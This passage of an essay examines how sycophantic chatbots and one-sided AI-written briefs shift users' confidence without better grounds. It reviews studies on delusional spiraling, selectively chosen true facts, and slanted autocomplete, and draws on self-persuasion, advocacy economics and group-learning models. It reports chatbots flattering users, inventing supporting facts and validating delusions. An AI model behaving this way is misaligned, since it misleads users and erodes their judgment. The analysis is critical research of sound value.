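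Each user's belief changes a great deal, however, because the examples keep fitting what she said. Suppose a hundred people each think it 30% likely that fluoride is making them tired. After long conversations with this chatbot, about thirty of them will be nearly certain that it is, and about seventy will be nearly certain that it isn't. The split would be the same whether or not fluoride was the cause, so none of them has learned anything about it.

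Asking for confirmation makes this worse. The user in the model voices a doubt as often as she feels one, which keeps the average steady, but the man who always asks to be proved right never gives the chatbot the other hypothesis to work with. If all hundred people behaved like him and took the examples at face value, they would all end up nearly certain about fluoride. Their mistake about where the examples came from would be enough to cause this, even if none of them reasoned in a motivated way about the answers.

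To test the model, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told an AI assistant (OpenAI's GPT-5.1) their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the assistant then showed them a new sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", an assistant told to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, while one told to disconfirm it might show 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the real rule, so the confirming assistant misled people with true examples, as the fluoride assistant did.

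| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting assistants could be due to chance, but among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. People given the random list did best by a wide margin, though more of them dropped out before giving a final rating. This suggests that people gain most from evidence chosen without regard to their guess, which a contradicting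 assistant doesn't provide because it chooses evidence to oppose the guess.

The default assistant did about as badly as the one told to confirm users' beliefs. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. If so, people can ask for confirmation without meaning to, just by saying what they think. However, the puzzle took only about five minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer. It might be harder to change someone's belief about their own health, or easier to make them overconfident in it.

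### Spirals made of true facts

In extreme cases, people come out of long chatbot conversations sure of something outlandish. The accountant Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* whether this could happen to a person who reasons perfectly.

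Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who starts out giving each of two competing claims a 50% chance of being true. In each round she states one of the claims as her opinion, and her current confidence in a claim is the chance that she states it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one of them. It picks the fact at random when replying impartially, but when replying sycophantically it gives whichever fact best supports what she just said. In the basic version, a sycophantic chatbot can also make that fact up. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers counted a catastrophe whenever the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim.

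The simulated user is "ideal" only in some respects. She calculates perfectly and knows exactly how strongly each kind of fact bears on the question, but in the basic version she wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. She also hears from nobody else, unlike Torres, who had a family, and the man with the fluoride theory, whose sister thinks he is wrong.

Catastrophes were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but they happened in half of conversations with one that always flattered and could invent facts. The rate was measurably higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem without removing it.

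Suppose that, under the same settings, a user asks in every round for support for the same false claim, and the chatbot mentions only true facts. In 64% of rounds, at least one of its two facts will favour her claim. If she assumes each fact was chosen impartially, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 when it supports the claim and divides them by 1.5 when it doesn't. In about 98% of conversations, she will be 99% sure of the false claim at some point in the 100 rounds, typically after a little over 40.

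A user who sees exactly the same facts, but discounts them because the chatbot selected them, ends up nearly sure of the truth after roughly the same number of rounds. She gets there because each opposing fact shows that the chatbot had nothing better to offer.

The chatbot's small supply of facts protects her. If it had twenty to choose from each time, it would almost always find one that supported the user's belief. After twelve answers, the trusting user would be 99% sure, while the careful one would have learned almost nothing, for the same reason that five favourable studies picked from twenty prove little.

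Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects flattery but has to work out from the replies how much of it there is. She did far better, though still worse than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent facts, her risk was highest at middling levels of sycophancy and fell once 60% or more of the replies were sycophantic, because the flattery became obvious. When it stuck to true facts, her risk kept rising with the level of sycophancy. They think this is because careful selection of facts is harder to detect than invention.

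If someone like her starts out 50% confident in a belief and accurately understands how the chatbot chooses its facts, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. If she is unsure how sycophantic the chatbot is, the same limit holds on average across the levels she thinks equally likely. A risk of up to 1% is serious for a product with a billion users, as Chandra and colleagues stress, but it is tiny compared with the risk to someone who thinks the chatbot is impartial. In theory, then, a user who asked for agreement and remembers doing so should be fairly safe.

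### Conversations with agreeable chatbots

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments about quarrels, with 2,405 participants in all. Two of them asked participants to imagine being someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then to read a reply that sided with either that person or the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either approve or disapprove of the participant's actions.

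People who read an approving reply about an imagined quarrel rated themselves more in the right than those who read a disapproving one, by 2.0 points on a 7-point scale in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. When the quarrel was their own, the difference was 1.0 point. Those who read approving replies were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. These effects did not depend on whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply, or on whether its tone was warm or machine-like.

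These gaps are between people who used an approving chatbot and people who used a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approving. The approving chatbot may therefore have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. Nobody could check who had been at fault in the 800 private quarrels, so that experiment measured changes in conviction but not accuracy.

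Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot more, and in two of the experiments said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found similar results in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. People again rated the agreeable chatbot's answers as better and were keener to use it in future.

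Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeable chatbots' one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while their validation made the conversation enjoyable. This matters for the fluoride case because the assistant's six paragraphs contained no flattery. If the finding carries over, training a model to stop complimenting users would make its answers to confirmation requests less pleasant but not much less persuasive.

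Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In it, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, one challenged it, and one, included for comparison, was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully.

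Feeling that one has learned something is weak evidence of learning, and people may write more when challenged because they are defending themselves. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, as in the number puzzle, and this result is more informative. In both experiments, people who used the default chatbot still got something close to agreement on demand.

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions, whereas the loop may run for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they studied how sycophantic AI changes the way people approach their closest relationships, not whether a belief keeps hardening from one day's conversation to the next.

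### What users do outside the laboratory

A study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 gives some idea of how often real conversations go this way. They used Claude itself to rate each conversation for "reality distortion potential". It rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as severe, meaning that the AI confirmed a delusion or presented fabricated information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. The fluoride exchange would probably count as moderate, a level that includes giving biased information.

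Among 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed. Outright fabrication was rare. Users most often sought out the distortion and built on it, and few tested it against reality. In most cases, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. The loop predicts this pattern. However, the users' prompts included "am I crazy?" and "give me your take", which are open questions on their face. Someone who asks whether they are crazy may be hoping for reassurance or may want a truthful answer.

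"Potential" here means that a conversation could lead someone to a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues could not measure what people believed before or after, so a user whose conversation was rated severe may have been just as convinced beforehand, or may have ignored the reply. Claude's ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could rate a conversation as severe when a human would call it moderate.

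For stronger evidence, the researchers looked for signs in the text that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some, for example, thanked the AI for opening their eyes or acted on a conspiracy theory. In another 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted. These are probably underestimates, since someone who realises the mistake a month later is unlikely to return to the conversation and say so.

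People who had sent the AI's messages often regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who had taken on false beliefs went on believing them. The same contrast appears in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got more approval than average, and those with signs of regrettable actions got much less.

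An obvious explanation is that senders can see the consequences when a message goes wrong, whereas a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. The man with the fluoride theory would give his six paragraphs a thumbs-up. His rating would show that he was pleased, but it is a poor guide to what he would want on reflection. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable reply.

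### Does it matter that the user asked?

In all the experiments described here, the researchers decided whether a participant got an agreeable chatbot. Participants gave their views on a quarrel, a political topic or a row of numbers, and some received agreement they hadn't asked for. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to explicitly ask for confirmation. They are therefore evidence about unrequested sycophancy, but the objection is about people who ask AI to confirm their beliefs.

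Li and colleagues propose that a reply is sycophantic when the user has given a cue, the model has shifted towards it, and the shift has made the answer less factually grounded, complete or independent. A request for confirmation is about as strong a cue as a user can give, and the definition makes no exception for shifts the user asked for. If chatbots already lean towards agreement by default, asking one to confirm a belief may not change its answer much. But models do respond to instructions about agreement. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling a chatbot not to merely agree cut the replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. An instruction to agree could plausibly make such replies much more common.

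Readers' responses are harder to predict, because people who ask for confirmation may be wary of the answer but also want to believe it. Suspicion doesn't always protect people. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet both kept spiralling. But many people who ask to be proved right will already be nearly certain, so an answer can't make them much surer.

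Comparing people who ask AI to confirm a belief with people who don't would prove little about the effect of asking, since the two groups differ from the start. A better experiment would recruit people with a moderately held belief and randomly assign half to ask an assistant to prove them right and half to ask it an open question. Comparing the two groups' confidence and accuracy afterwards would show the overall effect of the request. A third group could receive the same answers as the first, presented as replies to an open question. If the third group became more confident than the first, knowing that they had asked for confirmation would have made the first group more cautious about the answers. If both groups' confidence changed equally, the first group would be failing to take into account that they had asked to be proved right.

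The results would show how large the problem is, but the objection doesn't require it to be large. Premise 3 is only that some users who ask for agreement become more confident without gaining better grounds. It would be false only if almost everyone who asks fully discounted the answer, which many of Enke's participants failed to do.

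## Asking AI for a one-sided case

Campaigners, lawyers and debating students often ask AI for a one-sided case without wanting to believe it. But people who argue for a conclusion tend to drift towards believing it, even when they took up the argument for some other reason. These requests may therefore be harder cases for the user-directed test than a defender might think.

### Four uses of the same prompt

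Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control, and four residents type the same request into an assistant: "Write the strongest case for rent control and leave out the objections." A campaigner needs text for a leaflet. A student has to speak in favour at a debate. A landlord thinks rent control is a terrible idea and wants to know whether she has missed something. An undecided voter hopes to use the answer to make up his mind.

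They all receive much the same brief, and the campaigner, the student and the landlord were sensible to ask for it. The campaigner wants to persuade people, and AI is good at that. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that, among nearly 8,000 readers, political paragraphs written with AI moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The student wants material, and his opponents will raise the objections. The landlord has been making those objections for years, so a balanced survey would mostly repeat what she already knows.

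The voter wants to find out whether rent control is a good policy. As with fluoride, an assistant could write him a persuasive brief for either side. His is the only one of these requests that works against the user's own goal, and it does so only if he doesn't allow for the brief's slant.

Nothing in the wording distinguishes the voter's request from the others. The user-directed test passes all four requests, and a rule against one-sided briefs would exclude them all. An assistant could ask what the text is for, but the answer might not reveal much about how it will affect the user's own beliefs. The campaigner may want the brief to quiet her private doubts. By Friday, the student may have a firm opinion about rent control that he didn't have on Wednesday.

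### What arguing a side does to the arguer

Researchers call the student's change of mind self-persuasion, meaning that people who have to argue for a position come to think better of it. It is hard to measure in ordinary life because people mostly argue for what they already believe. Debating tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers assign positions at random.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely it was that several factual statements were true. For a motion expressing regret over the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, they judged whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought that Europe's passport-free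 travel area did their country more harm than good. They also estimated the chance that the side supporting their motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

Before debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated facts that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than those arguing against it did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that its supporters would win elsewhere. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Both sides seem to have shifted about equally on the facts, so a typical debater moved between three and four points towards their randomly assigned side. The assigned side had no clear effect on how debaters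 split money between two charities before the debate, and a small effect afterwards.

Averaged over all three measures, these effects are about a fifth as large as the average effect in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour large effects, and that experimenters may pick topics on which people are easily swayed.

But the gaps in debaters' beliefs did not clearly shrink after they spent an hour hearing the other side, even though they could then name more arguments for it. At the two online tournaments, about four-fifths of the remaining gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 among the rest, but they were just as biased about which side would win.

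Arguing a side also seems to have made the debaters somewhat less accurate. At the online tournaments, their answers gave them roughly a 65% chance of winning the prize. The judges, who answered the same questions without having to argue a side, had a 69% chance, but they may simply have known more.

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, found in ten experiments with 3,104 people that an incentive to advocate was enough to change people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias appeared even when the experimenters paid for accurate beliefs. Practising lawyers showed it too, although lawyers learn that they can argue for a client and keep their own judgment separate. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and beyond an advocate's control. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found that law students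 overestimated their own side's chances within 40 minutes of learning which side they would represent. It did not help to remind them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy.

This is partly because debaters think up more arguments for their own side and then don't correct for this. They treat arguments they searched for as if they had come across them by chance, much as Enke's participants ignored the numbers they couldn't see.

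But some of the effect may begin before a person assembles any arguments. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a blog post by two of the researchers who studied the debaters, describes an earlier experiment in which people bet on how well they had done in an intelligence test. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it. So the campaigner might become more confident in her view even if an assistant wrote every word of her leaflet, because she would still intend to persuade people with it.

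### When the AI supplies the arguments

The debaters had to invent their arguments, whereas someone who asks an AI for a brief only has to read it, which might make the brief less persuasive. Psychologists have evidence that arguments people produce themselves change their minds more, and for longer, than arguments they get from others, although this advantage shrinks when the arguments are hard to produce.

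An experiment with chatbots suggests that the AI's arguments can influence users more than the arguments they make themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 469 Americans argue about a political issue with a chatbot that always took the opposite side. Some participants argued for their own view and read the AI's case against it. They moved a fifth of a standard deviation further towards the other side than participants who argued against their own view and read the AI's defence of it. If producing arguments mattered most, the second group should have moved further.

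In that experiment, the participant and the AI argued for opposite sides, whereas the campaigner who gets a one-sided brief presents the arguments the AI gave her. The landlord is better placed because she reads a case against her own view. The experiment suggests that such a case can change people's views, though it doesn't show that the change brought them closer to the truth.

### Writing with an AI that favours one side

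*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch that led to a surge of research on slanted writing tools. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to agree with that answer in their paragraph as people writing without AI, and more of them said afterwards that they believed it.

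Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while an AI offered to complete their sentences with phrases that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words shifted.

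Another group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without its help. Writing with the AI changed opinions more than reading the list did. The voter who only reads his brief is somewhat like the people who read the list. The campaigner and the student, who will rework theirs, are closer to the people who wrote with the AI. If the comparison holds, the AI may be more likely to change the campaigner's and the student's opinions, even though their purposes are more innocent than the voter's.

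In the other experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand and used four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Participants who wrote with the AI again moved towards its side, while those who wrote without it did not. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the AI had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

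In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted AI assistant, then replayed each session to the writer and asked what they had been thinking. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion on the screen. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

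The writers then adopted the AI's points, putting them in their usual words and adding examples from their lives but mostly keeping the underlying idea. They felt in control throughout because they could delete any suggestion, although they couldn't choose which suggestions appeared. Bhat and colleagues found the same pattern in records of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected around the world.

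An AI can make a one-sided case for a user's view without being told to take a side. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals and had an AI write a paragraph expressing each view. Sometimes the AI had only the person's rating of their agreement, from 0 to 100. Participants could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time, and 63% of the time they preferred it to a paragraph they had written earlier. In about half of those cases, they explained that the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

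Readers judged the writers of paragraphs involving AI to be more extreme and more confident, without knowing which paragraphs those were. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet a new group of writers who were warned that it tends to do so edited no more than the earlier writers had, and liked the AI's version just as much. The study shows that people readily accept a stronger version of their view as an accurate statement of it, but it did not track whether the writers' own opinions changed afterwards.

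### Forgetting where the case came from

The campaigner may be aware that the brief is one-sided when she orders it, but a month later, after putting its points to dozens of neighbours in her own words, she may think of those points as conclusions she reached herself.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of memory in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people propose solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where the ideas had come from.

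| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they wrongly said 62% of the time that they had thought of it themselves. Guessing would have been wrong only half the time, since there were two possible answers. They also overestimated how well they had remembered. Students and campaigners who want to sound natural will also put an AI's arguments into their own words.

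The experiment probably overstates how often people would forget that a brief on rent control came from an AI. Each participant handled 40 ideas in one session, on topics the researchers had chosen to avoid strong feelings, and a single request about a local vote is easier to remember. But anyone who does forget that an argument came from an AI can no longer take into account that they asked for a one-sided case.

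### Whether ordering the slant protects the user

The researchers chose the slant in the autocomplete experiments, and few users noticed it, whereas the campaigner chose the slant of her own brief. Because of this difference, her brief passes the user-directed test and the slanted autocomplete fails it. But the difference affects what she ends up believing only if knowing about a slant weakens its effect.

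In conversation, knowing about a chatbot's bias seems to help people resist persuasion somewhat. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued against misconceptions that people held. Without a message about the chatbot's political bias, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With one of two such messages, it fell by 0.86 or 0.93 points, so the messages removed about a quarter of the effect. Because the chatbot was arguing against false beliefs, this resistance did not make people better judges.

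Warnings had no effect on people who were writing with the AI, possibly because people can suspect the motives of a chatbot they are talking to, as a separate party, while words in their own draft feel like their own. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

Someone who asks for a one-sided case also knows more about its slant than someone who is only warned of it. The campaigner knows which way the brief is slanted and why, and she never took it for a balanced account. The debaters in these studies are probably most like her. Nobody misled them about anything, and they knew their side had been assigned by chance, yet their beliefs still changed.

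Users may also be less likely to resist a slant they asked for. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked their assistant's position, noticed how one-sided it was and wrote against it. The landlord will probably read her brief critically too, but the campaigner agrees with hers, so disagreement won't prompt her to question it.

None of these experiments let people request a one-sided case for themselves and then measured what they believed. Nor did any compare people who read a brief to make a decision with people who reworked it for an audience. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after writing, on questions such as the death penalty, so they show that opinions changed but not that they became less accurate. The findings on debaters come closer to showing this because they concern beliefs about checkable facts.

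If the campaigner responds as the debaters did, she will finish her leaflet a few points more confident in her facts, with little to justify the change. Premise 3 still covers her even though her goal was not self-defeating, so the objection also applies to people who are not asking AI to settle their own minds. The harm to her is small, and she might accept it for the sake of a good leaflet, but the voter gets no benefit from his brief to offset the harm to him.

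## When one-sided argument helps people find the truth

The town's voters decide on rent control, and they can read leaflets from both the campaigner and her opponents. Lawyers in court can likewise each argue for one side because the jury hears both. A defender of one-sided briefs can therefore say that the objection is too narrow, since a brief that makes the person who ordered it overconfident may still leave the town better informed.

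In a bolder version of this reply, the bias itself is useful. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that when a scientist's values drive them to confirm a conclusion fixed in advance, those values can make scientists more reliable as a group, even if they impair that scientist's own thinking. If the same is true of people who use AI, premise 3 includes the harm to one user but leaves out the benefit to everyone else.

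### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments others make. They propose this to explain confirmation bias, which looks like a serious flaw if reasoning exists to help individuals reach true beliefs.

Confirmation bias makes sense in someone who is trying to persuade, since arguments for the other side don't help them. But a listener who couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones could be talked into anything. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments and more discerning when they judge other people's, especially if they disagree with the conclusion.

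Together these tendencies allow a division of labour. If the man with the fluoride theory argues with his sister, he will look for points in its favour, she will look for points against it, and each will check the other's. They can cover the question without either being even-handed, and with less work than if both had researched both sides. As evidence, Mercier and Sperber cite logic puzzles that most people get wrong alone but that groups often solve after arguing.

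One objection is that groups of biased people have made terrible decisions. Mercier and Sperber themselves cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Challenger disaster, and conservatism in science. They answer that people in such cases were not using reasoning to settle a disagreement. Someone who reasons alone, or among people who already agree, meets no critic, so the arguments all favor one side. According to the abstract of *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), when people prepare to defend an opinion that no one has challenged yet, their reasoning can likewise distort their judgment and allow false beliefs to persist.

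Other critics say that reasoning may have begun as a tool for arguing but has since become a tool for private reflection too. They may be right, but the reply about advocacy depends only on the claim that people judge other people's arguments better than their own, not on how reasoning evolved.

The answer about groupthink weakens the reply more, because a user alone with an obliging assistant is in the situation where the theory predicts trouble. The man was already good at finding arguments for his own side, and now the assistant finds him more while nobody fills his sister's role. He could judge the assistant's arguments critically, but he agrees with their conclusion, so he has little reason to look for faults.

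### What a buyer can learn from silence

One biased source can be enough if the listener is suspicious in the right way. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) showed this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can hide evidence but can't fake it.

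Suppose the seller of the flat on Mill Road has a surveyor's report that grades the building from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). The buyer knows the report exists, and the seller can show it or keep it back. If buyers assumed that a hidden report was average, every seller with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. Hidden reports would then be 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would do better to show theirs as well. That would leave 1s and 2s, and sellers with a 2 would show theirs to set themselves apart from the 1s. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the report, so a buyer who assumes a hidden report is a 1 will always get the grade right.

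This buyer knows what evidence the seller has and which way the seller leans, and draws the right conclusion when the seller says nothing. Milgrom and Roberts also considered an unsophisticated decision maker, who learns only what someone shows him. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain that such a person is more likely to get the information when the parties are opposed, since one will want to reveal what the other would hide. For example, a rival who hopes to buy the flat cheaply would gladly tell an unsophisticated buyer about a bad report.

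But competition is not always enough, since two agents selling flats on the same road may both keep quiet about next year's roadworks. According to *Paul Milgrom*, an encyclopedia article about one of the economists who developed the model, adversarial argument leads even a naive decision maker to the truth if the parties are equally well informed, both have evidence that anyone can verify, and one of them wants the decision that the decision maker would make with full information.

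A lone user with one AI may meet none of these conditions. There is no second party, and the assistant may invent evidence that the user can't check. Most users also can't infer anything from what the assistant leaves out. The voter, for example, doesn't know whether it left out two unfavorable studies of rent control or fifty.

The landlord is closer to the sophisticated buyer because she knows the usual objections. But if her brief never mentions the effect on new building, she can't infer that supporters have no good answer. She told the assistant to leave out the objections, so it would have skipped the topic even if it had an excellent answer. She would learn more by asking for the strongest case for rent control, including its best replies to critics, because a missing reply would then suggest that supporters don't have a good one.

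### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to find it. Their answer is the reply's best argument that two biased searchers can be better than one neutral one.

Suppose a city already has a mild rent control law, which the council could tighten, abolish or leave alone. Evidence may exist for tightening it, for abolishing it, for both or for neither. If the council sees evidence on only one side, it will change the law in that direction. If it sees evidence on both sides or none, it will leave the law alone. A researcher who looks into one side spends effort worth €100 and finds evidence 30% of the time.

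The council would like to pay for effort or evidence, but a court couldn't enforce a contract based on either, so the council can make payment depend only on what it eventually decides.

If the council hires one researcher to look into both sides, it has to tie her bonus to a change in the law, because she could earn a bonus for leaving the law alone by doing nothing. Looking into one side gives her a 30% chance of the bonus. Looking into the other side as well raises that only to 42%, because she gets the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds, so the second can cancel out what she found in the first. For those 12 extra percentage points to be worth €100 of effort, the bonus has to be about €833. The council then expects to pay €350 for €200 worth of work.

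Suppose the council hires two advocates instead. One gets a bonus only if the council tightens the law, and the other only if it abolishes it. Searching raises an advocate's chance of a bonus from zero to 21%, so a bonus of about €476 is enough to get each of them to search. The council gets the same two searches for an expected €200.

With $x$ for the probability that a search finds evidence, searching adds this much to the chance of a bonus:

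$$\text{second search by one researcher: } x(1-2x)\qquad\text{search by an advocate: } x(1-x)$$

The first quantity falls to zero when $x$ reaches one half. From that point on, no bonus will get a single researcher to look into both sides, but advocates will still search. Beniers and colleagues add that when evidence can turn up at different times, having the advocates search one after the other can cut the cost further, though decisions take longer or are based on less evidence.

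This reasoning explains a good deal about lawyers and government ministries, but much less about AI assistants. An assistant doesn't need a bonus to look into both sides. The voter can ask for the evidence for and against rent control in one sentence, at almost no extra cost. A similar problem could arise in training, though. If the people who rate answers prefer a clear verdict to a report that the evidence is mixed, a model might learn to stop once it has found something for one side. That would be a reason to give opposite sides to two assistants, but not to use only one of them. If the council sacked the advocate for abolition, it would save money, but it would see only evidence for tightening the law.

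### Groups of stubborn learners

Confirmation bias can help a group even when nobody in it is arguing. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) explains a computer model of this, a version of the one they published in 2024 in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*. Their example is slot machines, but the model works equally well with medical treatments.

A group of simulated doctors has to find the better of two treatments. Treatment B works 50% of the time and treatment A 49.9% of the time, so the difference is hard to detect. In each round, every doctor runs 1,000 tests of the treatment she currently thinks is better and shares the results with the whole group. If B happens to do badly for a while, everyone may switch to A. Nobody then tests B, so nobody discovers the mistake.

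Gabriel and O’Connor add confirmation bias by making each doctor more likely to ignore her colleagues' results the more they surprise her. She accepts a result with probability

$$p_{\text{accept}}=\lambda^{t}$$

where $\lambda$ is how likely her current beliefs made that result, and $t$ is the strength of her bias. If $t$ is zero, she accepts everything. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56% of the time when $t$ is 0.25 and 32% of the time when $t$ is 0.5. She always accepts the results of her own tests.

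Across the range tested, up to $t=0.75$, groups with more bias settled on the better treatment more often. Doctors who favoured B kept testing it despite unlucky results, until the evidence persuaded the others. But the more biased groups took much longer to agree. All the unbiased groups had agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased groups had still not agreed after 30,000.

The benefit also depends on every doctor having some chance of accepting unwelcome results. When Gabriel and O'Connor had doctors reject sufficiently unlikely results outright, some who preferred A never accepted the evidence for B, and the group could stay divided permanently. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk used a different learning model in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making* and also found a benefit for groups.

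Bias toward one's own view may not explain all of the improvement. A test of 1,000 patients has 1,001 possible outcomes, so even the result a doctor most expects has a probability of only about 2.5%. At $t=0.75$ she would accept that result about 6% of the time. The biased doctors therefore ignore most of their colleagues' results, including those that fit their own views. Gabriel and O'Connor note that other things that slow agreement, such as reduced communication, can help groups in the same way.

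The doctors in this model are selective about what they believe, but they share everything they find. An assistant that writes a one-sided brief withholds results before anyone can accept or reject them, and anyone who uses the model to defend such briefs has to explain away this large difference. The group also needs some members who favour each treatment. Even then, it may need thousands of rounds to find the right one, which is too slow for the man with the fluoride theory, who wants to know this month why he is tired.

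### One AI advocate or two

Researchers have directly tested whether an opponent makes a difference, as part of work on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is correct half the time. The judge can question the AI but hears from no opponent.

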